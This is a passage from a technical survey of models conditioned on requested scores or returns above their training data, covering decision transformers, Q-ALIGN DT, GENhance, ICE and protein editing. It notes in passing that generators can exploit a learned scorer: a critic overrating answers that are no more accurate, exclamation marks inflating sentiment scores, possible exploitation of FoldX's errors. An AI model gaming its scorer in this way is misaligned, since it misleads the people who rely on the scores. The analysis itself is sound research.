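| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9 | 76.6 |
| Entirely negative | 17.1 | 77.4 |

The starting model scored 63.8. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate but hardly reacted to the comments, so being able to read feedback is not enough to make a model follow it as a request. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that feedback-trained models may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong. Consistent with that warning, the feedback-trained model here also followed requests for bad work.

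The test comments, including the entirely positive ones, came from the pool that Luo and colleagues had collected for training. The experiment therefore confirms only that the model follows familiar feedback, and the claim about new combinations still rests on the comparison with images. To test that claim, researchers could remove all comments that praise both correctness and brevity, keep those that praise only one, and then request both. As with the invented web addresses, a success would show only that the model can combine known properties. Asking for "the clearest proof anyone has written" would be closer to asking for a score above any in the training data.

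Luo and colleagues then trained the model further on its own answers. In each round, the model wrote answers in response to praise from the pool, and GPT-5-nano wrote new comments on them. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 28.8% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses numeric rewards. Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave the GRPO model's answers higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

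Praise for brevity made training unstable in these rounds. When the prompt asked for concise answers, the model wrote short ones, the critic praised them, and the next round of training made the answers shorter still. Training stabilized after Luo and colleagues removed the comments about length from the pool.

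## Decision transformers asked for returns above their data

None of the chat-model experiments compared a request above the best training answer with a request just inside the range. Reinforcement learning researchers have made this comparison many times, because a game or robot simulator scores every attempt exactly and is easy to rerun. Their agents have responded very differently to requests above the range, and network design and the mix of training data explain much of the difference.

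### How the agent gets its target

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recorded episodes of video games and simulated robots. An episode consists of states (what the agent observes), actions and rewards. In front of each state they put the return-to-go, R, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. When the agent plays, a user chooses the first target R. If the user asks for 100 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 97. The recordings stay fixed throughout training, whereas online decision transformers add new episodes during training.

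Decision transformers use conditional training with a return in place of a score. Of the models for which researchers have plotted requested against achieved returns or scores in detail, they are the most similar to score-conditioned language models, though the comparison has limits.

An agent's target changes after every reward, whereas the score requested from a language model stays the same while it writes. An excessive request to an agent can therefore grow more extreme. Some agents receive the return-to-go divided by the number of steps left. Suppose a user asks such an agent for 5,000 in 1,000 steps, or 5 per step, and it earns only 4 per step. After 900 steps, 1,400 remains for the last 100 steps, so the target has risen to 14 per step.

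Luck also matters more for agents, because the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. A finished text usually gets the same score every time, unless an inconsistent human scores it. Finally, the decision transformer receives the return as a number, not as text, and starts with no knowledge of language. The robot versions had three layers and vectors of length 128, and they could learn that 11 is more than 10 only from the recordings.

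### Requested and achieved returns in the original paper

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range on four Atari games and four robot tasks. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. They matched almost perfectly on Pong and on HalfCheetah and Walker, two simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers requested a higher return than the best recorded episode had earned, and concluded that the method "is sometimes capable of extrapolation".

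The paper plots this finding but doesn't give numbers for individual requests. It does list the returns requested for its main results, which for two games were about five times the best return in the data. We can use these to estimate the best return for those two games.

| Game | Best return in the data | Request | Decision transformer | Same network with no request | Professional player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
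| Seaquest | About 290 | 1,450 | 1,129 | 969 | 42,055 |
| Qbert | About 500 | 2,500 | 2,216 | 2,464 | 13,455 |

The network given no request only imitates the recordings, yet it also scored several times the stated best return. Imitation alone may be able to beat the recorded games, or the researchers may have measured the best return on a different basis from the scores. Either way, we can't credit the request with the high scores. On Seaquest the request may have added 160 points, but that is about as large as the variation between training runs.

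The robot tasks are scored from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from one partly trained agent that reaches about a third of expert level, while "medium-replay" data contain everything an agent experienced on its way to that level. The requested scores were about 51 for HalfCheetah, 111 for Hopper (a one-legged robot) and 109 for Walker, so at least the Hopper and Walker requests were almost certainly above any score in the medium data.

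| Robot | Medium data: with request | Medium data: plain imitation | Medium-replay data: with request | Medium-replay data: plain imitation | Medium-replay data: imitating the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 43.1 | 36.6 | 4.3 | 40.8 |
| Hopper | 67.6 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 27.6 | 70.6 |
| Walker | 74.0 | 77.3 | 66.6 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Average | 61.4 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 22.9 | 60.6 |

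On medium data, where most episodes are of similar quality, an expert-level request made no difference on average. On medium-replay data, it raised the average from 22.9 to 62.0, about the level of an agent that imitates only the best tenth of the data. The request helped the agent pick out good behaviour that was already in the data, but nothing here suggests that it produced anything better.

### Coverage and determinism

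Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when an agent can be relied on to deliver the return a user requests. They assume episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Two quantities matter:

- α measures return coverage. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded behaviour must earn exactly the requested return.
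- ε measures chance. In any state, the probability that an action has something other than its usual result must be at most ε.

The target must also fall by the reward earned at each step, as it does in a decision transformer. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, they proved that

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a 10-step task where one action in 10,000 has an unusual result, the agent falls short by at most 0.12 if a tenth of the episodes earn the requested return. If only one episode in 1,000 earns it, the bound is 10.02, which is useless because no agent can fall short by more than 10 on this task.

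In a fully predictable environment, ε is 0 and the agent achieves any return that has some coverage, however rare. A return above the training range has no coverage, so α is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee, even in such an environment.

Real agents also have limited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a second bound for that case, which again grows in proportion to 1/α. Its main data term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that term takes 16 times as many episodes. They note that a simple, well-structured model could learn about high returns from low-return episodes, but the bound still assumes coverage.

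The requested return may need to be very high before it leads a model to choose the right action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a predictable task with two routes, one giving 1 point per rewarded step and the other 0.5. The recorded player seldom stayed on the better route for long, so an episode with a total return of 2 is about six times as likely to have used the worse route, and a model asked for 2 would favour that route. Only a return above half the number of steps proves that the episode used the better route. In a 20-step version, at most one recorded episode in 20 billion would earn more than 10.

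### High returns that came from luck

Even asking for a return within the training range can fail if the high returns came from luck. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The safe button always gives a return of 0.9, while the lottery button gives 1 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the player pressed each button half the time and averaged 0.5.

Every episode that earned 1, the highest return in the data, used the lottery button, so an agent asked for 1 always presses it and averages 0.1. If asked for 0.9, it would press the safe button every time and earn more on average.

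Lowering the requested return doesn't always help. Suppose a good button gives a return of 1 on 90% of attempts and a bad one on 10%, and both give 0 otherwise. If the recorded player chose the good button only 10% of the time, each button accounts for half of the successful episodes (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). An agent asked for a return of 1 then presses them equally often and averages 0.5. That beats the recorded player's 0.18 but is well short of the 0.9 it would average by always pressing the good button, and the only other return it could be asked for is 0.

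An erratic human rater could cause the same problem for text. If a risky joke occasionally earns a 10 and a careful answer reliably earns a 9, a model trained on those ratings will tell the joke when asked for a 10.

### Returns that no single episode earned

A return can be higher than any in the data from one starting point but common in the rest of the data. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, retold here as a road map, half of the episodes that start at A go to a junction, where they all turn left and earn nothing. Episodes that start at B go to the same junction, turn right and earn 1. An agent starting at A could also earn 1 by turning right at the junction, but no episode from A did so, so the response to a request for 1 at A is undefined.

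The decision transformer has a further problem because its input includes the episode's history. At the junction, that history shows that the agent came from A, and every recorded agent that came from A turned left. Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem by estimating the value of each action from the value of the state that follows. They use the episodes from B to estimate that turning right at the junction is worth 1, then use that value to estimate the value of the road from A.

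A neural network might still generalise, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated point that had to get round a wall. They compared the decision transformer with RvS, a plain network that is given only the current state and the target. In an easy version, copying the most common first moves brought the point to a place from which other recordings reached the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. RvS failed too after the researchers added recordings that set off in another direction. It had evidently succeeded earlier by copying the most common behaviour, not by responding to the target.

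Chen and colleagues had a more encouraging result on a map with 20 locations. They trained a decision transformer on 1,000 random walks and used it to find short routes. Of the routes it generated, 15.8% were new combinations of parts of recorded walks. In this experiment the network predicted the return as well as the action, and the researchers weighted its return predictions towards high values. The targets therefore stayed close to the returns the network predicted were possible.

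*Reinformer* (2024) turns this into a general method. The network predicts the highest return that the data support from the current point and uses it as the target, which avoids asking for excessive returns. It learns the prediction by expectile regression, which penalises a guess that is too low more than one that is too high. If recorded returns from some point were 10, 20 and 30, ordinary regression would predict 20. With underestimates weighted 99 times as heavily as overestimates, the prediction is 29.7.

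### Agents that collapse

Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS and the decision transformer on Walker. With medium-replay data, in which most episodes earn little, RvS achieved much lower returns once the requested return passed a point near the best recorded one, but with better data its achieved return stayed level. The decision transformer's achieved return stayed level on all the datasets.

They tested their explanation, that the decision transformer can ignore the return, by joining the return and the state into a single token. The modified agent followed its target return closely within the range of the training data, but its performance deteriorated quickly when the target was above that range.

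On HalfCheetah, RvS collapsed when asked for expert-level returns. It scored 16.2 after training on medium data and −0.4, slightly worse than acting at random, after training on medium-replay data. Capping requests at the highest return in the training data is simple but not always best. On one Walker dataset, RvS did best when asked for 80% of that return, and on two others when asked for 100%.

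Nguyen and colleagues therefore changed the training in two ways. They sampled high-return episodes more often, and they added a penalty for episodes in the top 5%. For each of these, they raised the recorded return by a random amount, far enough to reach or exceed the best in the data, and trained the network to choose the recorded action anyway:

penalty = average of (recorded action − action chosen for the raised return)²

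This trains the network to plateau by adding examples that request scores above the data's range and teach it to act as the best recorded agents did. The average score of RvS over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5, and its two HalfCheetah scores rose to 42.2 and 40.4. Without the penalty, sampling good episodes more often did not prevent the collapse. Applying the penalty to all episodes also worked badly on medium-replay data, because it taught the agent to answer high requests with mediocre actions.

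They also report returns far above the best in the data on Qbert and Seaquest, where they again requested five times that level. But plain imitation also matched these results. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, their method scored 19.1 on Qbert and 1.4 on Seaquest, and imitation scored 17.3 and 2.1.

### Agents that barely respond

What protects the decision transformer from collapse can also make it miss the return it is asked for. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, studied one that controlled a four-legged robot called Ant. For every target they tried, the agent earned much more than they had requested. Its first attention layer put most of its weight on states and little on returns, so the target only weakly influenced the agent's actions.

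Their own design, RADT, processes states and actions separately from returns. One attention layer takes only returns as its attention targets, and its weights must add up to one, so all of its weight goes to returns. A second component uses the current return to rescale the vectors for the state and action at the same step. Tanaka and colleagues report that RADT cut the average gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on robot tasks and 34.4% on Atari. They wanted precise control, for example to create video game opponents of different strengths, so their measure counts exceeding the target as a failure.

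In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested at least 32 targets per dataset, where Tanaka and colleagues had used seven. They found that decision transformers and several successors hardly responded to the target on HalfCheetah. They measured the root mean squared error between requested and achieved scores. The targets ran from 0 to 100 for every dataset, so with medium data many were probably above the training range.

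We can interpret these errors by calculating the error for some simple patterns of behaviour. Plain imitation scores roughly 43 on HalfCheetah's medium data.

| Hypothetical agent | Error over targets from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Scores 43 whatever the target | 29.7 |
| Matches the target up to 43, then stays at 43 | 24.8 |
| Matches the target up to 43, then drops to 0 | 55.4 |
| Matches the target up to 65, then stays at 65 | 12.0 |

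The decision transformer's error was 29.2, almost the same as that of an agent that ignores its target. RADT's was 25.2, close to that of an agent that follows its target and then plateaus. Different curves can produce the same error, so these matches are only suggestive.

On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, RADT's error was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the decision transformer. An error that large means RADT was far from its target on many requests, as it would be if it collapsed when asked for returns above the data's range. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with joined tokens suggests that a network that can't ignore the return would collapse this way.

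Chen and colleagues' near-perfect match on HalfCheetah also came from medium-replay data, but their targets stopped at about 50. The decision transformer's returns may have tracked low targets in both studies but not high ones, although an error of 30.9 suggests that they didn't track even the low ones very closely.

### A penalty for putting actions in the wrong order

Yang and Zhang propose Q-ALIGN DT, which trains the agent to choose better actions when the target is higher. The method evaluates actions with a Q-function, Q(s, a), a second network that estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. The Q-function learns by dynamic programming, so it can combine information from different episodes.

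During training, the program adds a random amount δ to the target and compares the agent's new action with its original one. If δ is positive, the new action should have at least as high a Q-value. If δ is negative, its Q-value should be no higher. When the order is wrong, the penalty is the size of the difference:

penalty = |Q(s, new action) − Q(s, original action)|

Suppose the agent's action has a Q-value of 400 when the target is 5,000. If raising the target to 6,000 leads to an action worth 390, the penalty is 10. If the new action is worth 401 or 450, there is no penalty. The full loss adds a weighted version of this penalty to the usual loss for imitating the data. Yang and Zhang deliberately penalized only cases where a higher target led to a worse action. When they also rewarded the agent for widening gaps between action values that were already in the right order, its score on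 medium data fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker.

Over nine robot datasets, the average error was 9.0, compared with 21.4 for the decision transformer and 18.6 for RADT. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the error was only 1.2. Those data include recordings of an expert, so most targets were inside the training range, and the agent met them almost exactly.

HalfCheetah's medium data provide the strongest evidence in this group of studies that an agent can score higher than the recordings it was trained on. Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3, which is probably well above the best recording, since all the recordings come from one agent of roughly constant ability. Its error of 12.4 is close to the 12.0 that an agent would have if it followed its target up to 65 and then plateaued.

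The score fell to 42.8 when Yang and Zhang removed the penalty, so the gain did not come from the high request alone. The score also depended on the size of the random changes, rising from 43.3 when δ had a standard deviation of 500 to 66.7 at 1,000. The main experiments used a standard deviation of 15,000, although an expert earns about 12,100 on this task. The agent therefore trained on many targets far above any return in the recordings, with the Q-function to judge its responses. It did better than its data when asked for more, but it had already seen such requests in training.

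The method depends on a useful Q-function. The rank correlation between predicted values and actual returns was 0.94 on Hopper, but 0.26 on a maze task where the agent is rewarded only at the goal. Yang and Zhang describe the weak signal on such tasks as a limitation.

### Very large requests

Yang and Zhang also prove what their agent does as the requested return R grows without limit. For a fixed Q-function,

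action chosen for R → the action a with the highest Q(s, a), as R → ∞

The proof starts with the case where the requested return is higher than any in the data. No recorded example has that target, so the imitation loss disappears and only the penalty remains. The penalty is zero only if the agent's action has a Q-value at least as high as that of every recorded action in the same state.

The theorem gets from there to the best of all actions by assuming full support, meaning that every possible action appears in the data for every state. No finite dataset can satisfy this for a robot, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force applied at a joint. Without full support, the agent could also avoid the penalty by choosing an unrecorded action whose value the Q-function overestimates, an example of the general problem of errors in a learned scorer. The proof also assumes that the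 network's response to each target can be adjusted independently, but a real network uses the same weights for all targets.

Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem implies a plateau, because two extremely large requests lead to the same action. The plateau can still be higher than the return of the best recorded episode, because choosing the most valuable action at every step can combine good parts of several episodes, such as the road from A and the right turn at the junction.

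A second theorem shows that a Q-function trained on targets raised above every recorded return converges to the values of the best policy that can be built from recorded actions. Yang and Zhang used smaller increases on several tasks because large ones can make training unstable.

### Conditions for each outcome

All four outcomes for a request above the training range appear in these studies, though the evidence for each is not equally direct.

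| Outcome | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded behaviour | The network can't ignore the target, and few recorded episodes have high returns | RvS on Walker and HalfCheetah |
| No effect | The network can give the target very little weight | The decision transformer on HalfCheetah |
| Plateau | Training links excessive targets to the best recorded actions | RvS with Nguyen and colleagues' penalty |
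| Better than the data, up to a limit | A Q-function judges the agent's responses to excessive targets during training | Q-ALIGN DT on HalfCheetah's medium data |

A plateau is hard to distinguish from no effect on medium data because the average and best episodes are so similar. Distinguishing them requires varied data such as medium-replay, where imitating all the episodes works much worse than imitating only the best ones.

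A language model that reads its requested score as separate tokens can also give them little attention. This makes it more like the decision transformer than RvS, so its performance is more likely to level off than collapse when the requested score is too high. But pretraining on ordinary text also teaches it something about what a high score means, and none of these agents had such pretraining.

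## Tests that withhold the highest-scoring examples

Researchers who work with text have no simulator, but they can run a similar test. They remove every example that scores above a cut-off, train the model on the rest and ask it for scores above the cut-off. A scorer trained on the full range then grades the outputs.

The design needs two scorers. The training scorer labels examples or chooses between candidates, so it must also be built without the hidden examples. The full-range scorer, which the papers call an oracle, only grades the finished outputs. Because the hidden examples exist, the researchers know that text with the requested score is possible.

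### Naming a hidden star rating

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) ran a simple version of this test in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*. They trained small networks on Yelp reviews with 1 to 3 stars, then requested reviews with 4 or 5. The score here measures how positive a review is, not how well it is written.

When asked for ratings above the training range, the models produced the requested rating 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the network and how the number was encoded, compared with 43% to 54% for ratings within the range. These figures are rough because the classifier that judged the outputs was only about 65% accurate. The mean squared error was between 1.8 and 2.3 in five of the seven versions. A model that always wrote 3-star reviews would have an error of 2.5 if half the requests were for 4 stars and half for 5, so these results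 look much like a plateau.

Results could be far worse when each rating had its own learned vector. One such model, trained on 2 to 5 stars, had an error of 15.7 when prompted for 1-star reviews. The largest possible error is 16, so it must have written 5-star reviews almost every time.

Text length extrapolated much better. One network, trained on sentences of up to 20 words, was asked for sentences of 21 to 30 words. It produced exactly the requested length in 93% of cases when it received the length as a plain number, and in 10% when each length had its own vector. The network also received the current length at every step, so it could learn to stop when the two numbers matched, which works at any length. No such rule produces a 5-star review, because that requires words that are rare in 3-star reviews.

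### GENhance: shifting one number

Chan, Madani and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation*, built a model that doesn't need the name of a level. In their system, GENhance, an encoder compresses a text into a vector and a decoder turns the vector back into text. One number in the vector, z, stands for the quality of interest. The encoder learns from pairs of texts to rank the better one higher on z. To improve a text, the program shifts z and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

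new text = decoder(z + Δ, rest of the vector)

For film reviews, Δ was 5% of the standard deviation of z in the training data. The encoder then ranked 25,000 outputs, and the researchers graded the top 1,000.

One test of GENhance used a collection of reviews in five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with all positive reviews removed. Starting from neutral reviews, 87.7% of GENhance's outputs were positive and 21.4% were strongly positive. An ordinary generator with a separate ranker reached 65.1% and 11.4%, so ranking many candidates accounts for much of the success. GENhance's advantage was larger when the top 10,000 outputs were kept, of which 76.3% were positive, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary generator.

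Salesforce's *Learning to Extrapolate with Generative AI Models* explains that an encoder trained only on human reviews might rank generated ones badly. GENhance therefore also trains its encoder on reconstructed reviews, which raised the share of generated reviews that were strongly positive from 9.3% to 21.4%. Putting 200 mildly positive reviews, which score near the cut-off, back into the training data raised the share to 49.7%.

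Human judges compared outputs from the GENhance model trained without positive reviews with real, mildly positive reviews. They rated GENhance's outputs more positive in 45% of pairs and less positive in 48%, but more fluent in 34% and less fluent in 50%. These results support a gain of about one sentiment class above the training range, with some loss of fluency.

### Learning small edits and repeating them

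Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, replaced the shift in a vector with edits to the text itself. They call their method Iterative Controlled Extrapolation, or ICE. For Yelp, they hid the 1-star and 5-star reviews and trained on the rest:

1. A program blanks out a random stretch of a review, up to 12 tokens long, and a pretrained language model fills the gap.
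2. The training scorer estimates the rating of both versions. The program keeps the pair only if they differ by less than 0.4 stars.
3. Each pair gives two training examples, one from the lower version to the higher with an "increase" token, and one in the other direction with a "decrease" token.
4. A second language model, the editor, learns from 100,000 pairs to produce the new version from the old version and the token.

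"The food was good" and "The food was really good" could form such a pair. To improve a review, the editor rewrites it ten times, each time taking the latest version and the "increase" token as input. It can work alone, or it can write five candidates at each step, and the training scorer is used to select one. If each edit changed the score by at most 0.4 stars, raising a review from 2 stars to above 4.5 would take at least seven edits.

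The researchers also trained a one-step model on the same pairs, replacing the "increase" or "decrease" token with the new version's score written as text. This let them ask the model directly for an unseen score. The table shows how many of 1,831 reviews, all originally with 2 to 4 stars, passed each target according to the full-range scorer.

| Method | Targets in the training range, average (%) | Above 4.5 stars (%) | Below 1.5 stars (%) |
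|---|---|---|---|
| One random rewrite | 31.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Steering with the training scorer (PPLM) | 52.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Unseen score requested in one step | 77.3 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Ten random rewrites, scorer choosing | 66.3 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| GENhance, best of 50 | 90.8 | 48.2 | 29.1 |
| ICE without the scorer | 94.7 | 44.6 | 30.5 |
| ICE with the scorer | 92.1 | 63.8 | 58.2 |

ICE with the scorer reached the hidden range in 61.0% of cases on average, against 21.5% for the one-step request. But it used the scorer to select from 50 candidates in total, while the one-step model didn't use the scorer at all. ICE without the scorer averaged 37.6%, which is the fairer comparison. Random rewrites selected by the scorer did nearly as well, at 32.4%, so the learned edits and the selection each contributed, and combining them worked best.

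Padmakumar and colleagues point out that the one-step model was also handicapped by training only on small edits and then having to make large ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because it passed the 3.5-star target 78% of the time, and many of those reviews must have needed an edit larger than 0.4 stars. They don't report what the model did when asked for exactly 4, the highest score in its training data, so we can't tell whether asking for a higher score helped.

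### More stable proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a language model can treat as tokens. Padmakumar and colleagues used ICE to make part of the human protein ACE2 more stable. The score is the change in free energy from the natural version, which scores 0. Lower scores mean greater stability. Training scores ranged from −4 to 10. The final scores came from FoldX, a program that estimates stability from the protein's physical structure.

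In the paper's worked example, ten edits brought the protein to −5.57. That was better than the average of −4.66 across 10,000 generated proteins, but the best 100 averaged −7.94. The share below −5 rose from 0.1% after two edits to 4% after five and 36% after ten. The training scorer's average estimate moved only from −3.45 after the fifth edit to −3.57 after the tenth, so the researchers couldn't use it to decide when to stop. It was still useful for choosing between candidates, because without it only 6.2% of the proteins ended below −5.

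The researchers did not run a one-step comparison on proteins. The model's vocabulary contained only amino acids, so they could not write a score in the input.

### Why a direction can carry over when a level does not

A one-step request for 5 stars depends on p(review | 5), but no training example has 5 stars. ICE's editor learns p(new review | old review, increase), and half of its training examples contain the "increase" token. During use, the token is the same as in training, and only the old review gradually becomes less like the training data. ICE therefore achieves scores above the training range without requesting them.

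The method assumes the same changes that improve a 3-star review will also improve a 4-star one. Adding "really" can make a review more positive at many levels of enthusiasm. Adding detail to a two-sentence answer may improve it, but a tenth addition may not. Padmakumar and colleagues expect the assumption to hold better in some tasks than in others.

*Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (Hager, Khan and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy example in which each of 16 binary digits raises or lowers the score independently of the others. A random search of 10,000 steps reached a score of 244.7. A small network trained only on the steps that had improved the score then reached the maximum, 314.2, in four edits. Because the digits affect the score independently, the network could combine improvements that the search had never had all at once.

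### Are many edits necessary?

Hager and colleagues applied the same idea to the Yelp and ACE2 tasks. Their search proposes a random rewrite, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the training scorer and on how much of the original has changed. They select some of the versions produced during the search and train an editor to turn each one into the next.

On Yelp reviews, an editor trained to go directly from the original to the best version reached the withheld score range 73.4% of the time with one edit. An editor trained to take four steps reached it at most 69.2% of the time. The single-edit instruction is only to make the review positive or negative, with no target score. Direction therefore seems to matter more here than the number of edits.

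However, the search itself reached the hidden range in 80.9% of cases on the test reviews. If it did about as well when it generated the training data, the editor learned from many examples in the range that was supposed to be hidden. The protein results are stronger evidence, because the editor went well past the search that had produced its data:

| Method | Edits or search steps | Below −5 (%) | Below −6 (%) | Below −7 (%) |
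|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENhance with scorer | 1 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| ICE with scorer | 10 | 36.1 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Hager and colleagues' search | 83 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Their editor, one edit | 1 | 60.9 | 41.8 | 24.2 |
| Their editor, three edits | 3 | 74.8 | 61.6 | 46.4 |

Three edits were clearly better than one on this task, and running the search ten times longer fell far short of both. The editor in the table also predicted a score for each version it wrote. These predictions weren't needed, since leaving them out gave 78.5% below −5.

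The comparison with ICE is less certain. Hager and colleagues could not reproduce ICE's reported results with the released code, so they used the figures from the original paper. ICE's developers told them that results vary widely between runs.

*A Variational Perspective on Generative Protein Fitness Optimization* (Bogensperger, Narnhofer and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of steering a different kind of model, which turns random noise into a protein over 32 steps. One version takes the requested score as an input. The other adjusts each step to bring a separate predictor's estimate closer to the requested score. Both were asked for a score of 1, the top of the full scale. The tests used GFP, a fluorescent protein, and AAV, a virus whose shell is useful in gene therapy.

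| Task | Training range | Score as an input | Push from a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFP, medium | 0.01 to 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| GFP, hard | 0 to 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| AAV, medium | 0.29 to 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| AAV, hard | 0 to 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The push outperformed the version with the score as an input in every comparison, by the widest margin where the training range was furthest from the requested score. A plain push towards higher predictions worked about as well as a push towards 1, so the target mainly set the direction of the push. The version with the score as an input still ended above its training range on all four tasks, so requesting an unseen score is evidently not hopeless. But this version made poor use of the requested score when Bogensperger and colleagues varied it on the hard tasks. Part of its success may therefore have had other causes.

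Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) describes a model trained to rewrite a text into a similar one whose scores fall in a target range. After training, the model rewrites a text several times to bring its scores closer to the user's target. Each target in training is one that the rewritten text meets, so the model would still not have been trained on a target above every score in the data.

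### How errors add up

Mistakes can carry over from one edit to the next. If each edit has a 95% chance of keeping all the facts of a review, ten independent edits have a 60% chance of keeping them. In one printed ICE example, a nail salon goes from "just okay" to "great" in six versions. The long wait and the unsupervised children are still there but are now minor annoyances, and "I dried quickly" has become a claim of drying in under 15 minutes.

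Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their editor can change a review's meaning, but they didn't measure fluency. Hager and colleagues did, using the median change in perplexity under GPT-2. The median increase was 0.13% with their single edit, 0.36% to 0.47% with four edits, and 0.75% with the full search of almost 500 steps. These increases are small, but perplexity doesn't measure whether an edit preserves meaning. In one of their randomly chosen samples, a single edit turned a review of a park into a complaint about food.

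Edits can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose each edit raises the score by 0.3 with probability p and lowers it by 0.3 otherwise:

average gain per edit = 0.3 · (2p − 1)

On average, ten edits raise the score by 2.4 if p is 0.9, by 0.6 if p is 0.6, and not at all if p is 0.5. If p falls as the text moves away from the training data, progress levels off. A scorer can delay this by rejecting bad edits, as long as it still ranks candidates correctly.

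In ICE's test on the AAV shell protein, all training scores were below 0, and editing started from the natural protein, which scores 0. The training scorer was weak in the hidden range, where its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true scores, compared with 0.82 in its training data. After ten edits guided by this scorer, 22.3% of the proteins scored higher than the natural one, but most scored lower, and the average was −1.04. Without the scorer, 18.8% scored higher, so its guidance added little.

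### Can we trust the full-range scorer?

On Yelp, both of Padmakumar and colleagues' scorers were RoBERTa-Large models fine-tuned on overlapping reviews. They may therefore share mistakes, and if they do, the full-range scorer will often overrate the same text that the training scorer overrates. The nail salon review has no exclamation marks in its first four versions and six in its fifth. Exclamation marks are a reasonable sign of enthusiasm, but adding them is also an easy way to raise a score. This makes the human comparisons of GENhance's reviews a useful check.

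FoldX doesn't share the training scorer's network, which makes the ACE2 results more convincing. But it also supplied the training labels, so a model could learn to exploit FoldX's errors. Only a laboratory test could confirm that the proteins are stable. The GFP and AAV results depend on networks trained on the full range of measured proteins, including those with high scores, but these networks still have to score new sequences unlike those in their data.

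Withholding examples from fine-tuning also doesn't remove them from the pretraining data. Hager and colleagues didn't compare against chatbots because chatbots have almost certainly been trained on glowing reviews. The same concern applies less strongly to GENhance, ICE and their own editor, which use T5 models pretrained on large amounts of web text. The Yelp tests therefore measure whether a model can produce a kind of text whose scores were missing from its training, not whether it can write something better than all the text it was trained on.

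For that harder question, developers have no hidden examples to train a full-range scorer on. They can test a protein in a laboratory or run a program against tests, but to score an essay better than any in the corpus, they need a judge who can recognise that it is better.

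## Raising the target step by step in online training

A game or robot simulator can score an attempt that is better than anything in the training data. If an agent keeps playing and trains on its own results, the highest score in its training data rises each time the agent exceeds it. Quark does this for text, using quantile tokens. The online decision transformer uses numeric returns, so it also requires choosing how far above the current range to set the target.

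### Training on its own attempts

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, first trained a decision transformer on recorded episodes and kept the best recordings in a store. They then repeated four steps:

1. The agent plays one episode with a high target return, choosing its actions partly at random so that it tries new things.
2. The episode goes into the store, and the oldest one drops out.
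3. A program relabels the new episode with the return that the agent actually earned.
4. The agent trains on episodes from the store for 300 updates.

The target in the first step stayed at twice an expert's return. On Hopper, the target was 7,200. If an episode with that target earned 2,500, the agent trained on it as an example of how to earn 2,500. No training example had the label 7,200, so every target in the loop was above the training range.

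The table shows average scores before and after 200,000 steps of online play, on the scale where an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Medium data: before | Medium data: after | Medium-replay data: before | Medium-replay data: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.0 | 97.5 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Walker | 72.2 | 76.8 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 42.7 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Ant | 91.3 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 91.6 |

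The online decision transformer gained 6.2 points on average, with more than half of the gain coming from Hopper's medium data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the value of actions instead of following a target, gained only 0.7 points. It started higher, though, and the two methods finished with similar scores. In a simple maze with a reward only at the goal, the online decision transformer improved from 53.1 to 88.5.

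Zheng and colleagues also varied the target on Hopper. Before online training, the achieved return rose with the target up to about 85% of expert level and then stayed flat, even for much larger targets. After online training, the agent performed near its best even when the target was only about 10% of expert level. It had learned one good way of hopping and used it for almost any target, although exceptionally large targets made it perform slightly worse.

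Zheng and colleagues also tried percentile targets. In the runs they plotted, the target was the 70th to 95th percentile of the returns in the store, or roughly 1,800 to 3,000. The fixed target of 7,200 beat all of them, and higher percentiles beat lower ones. The comparison used a single dataset and measured only the return.

### Three ways to ask for a high reward

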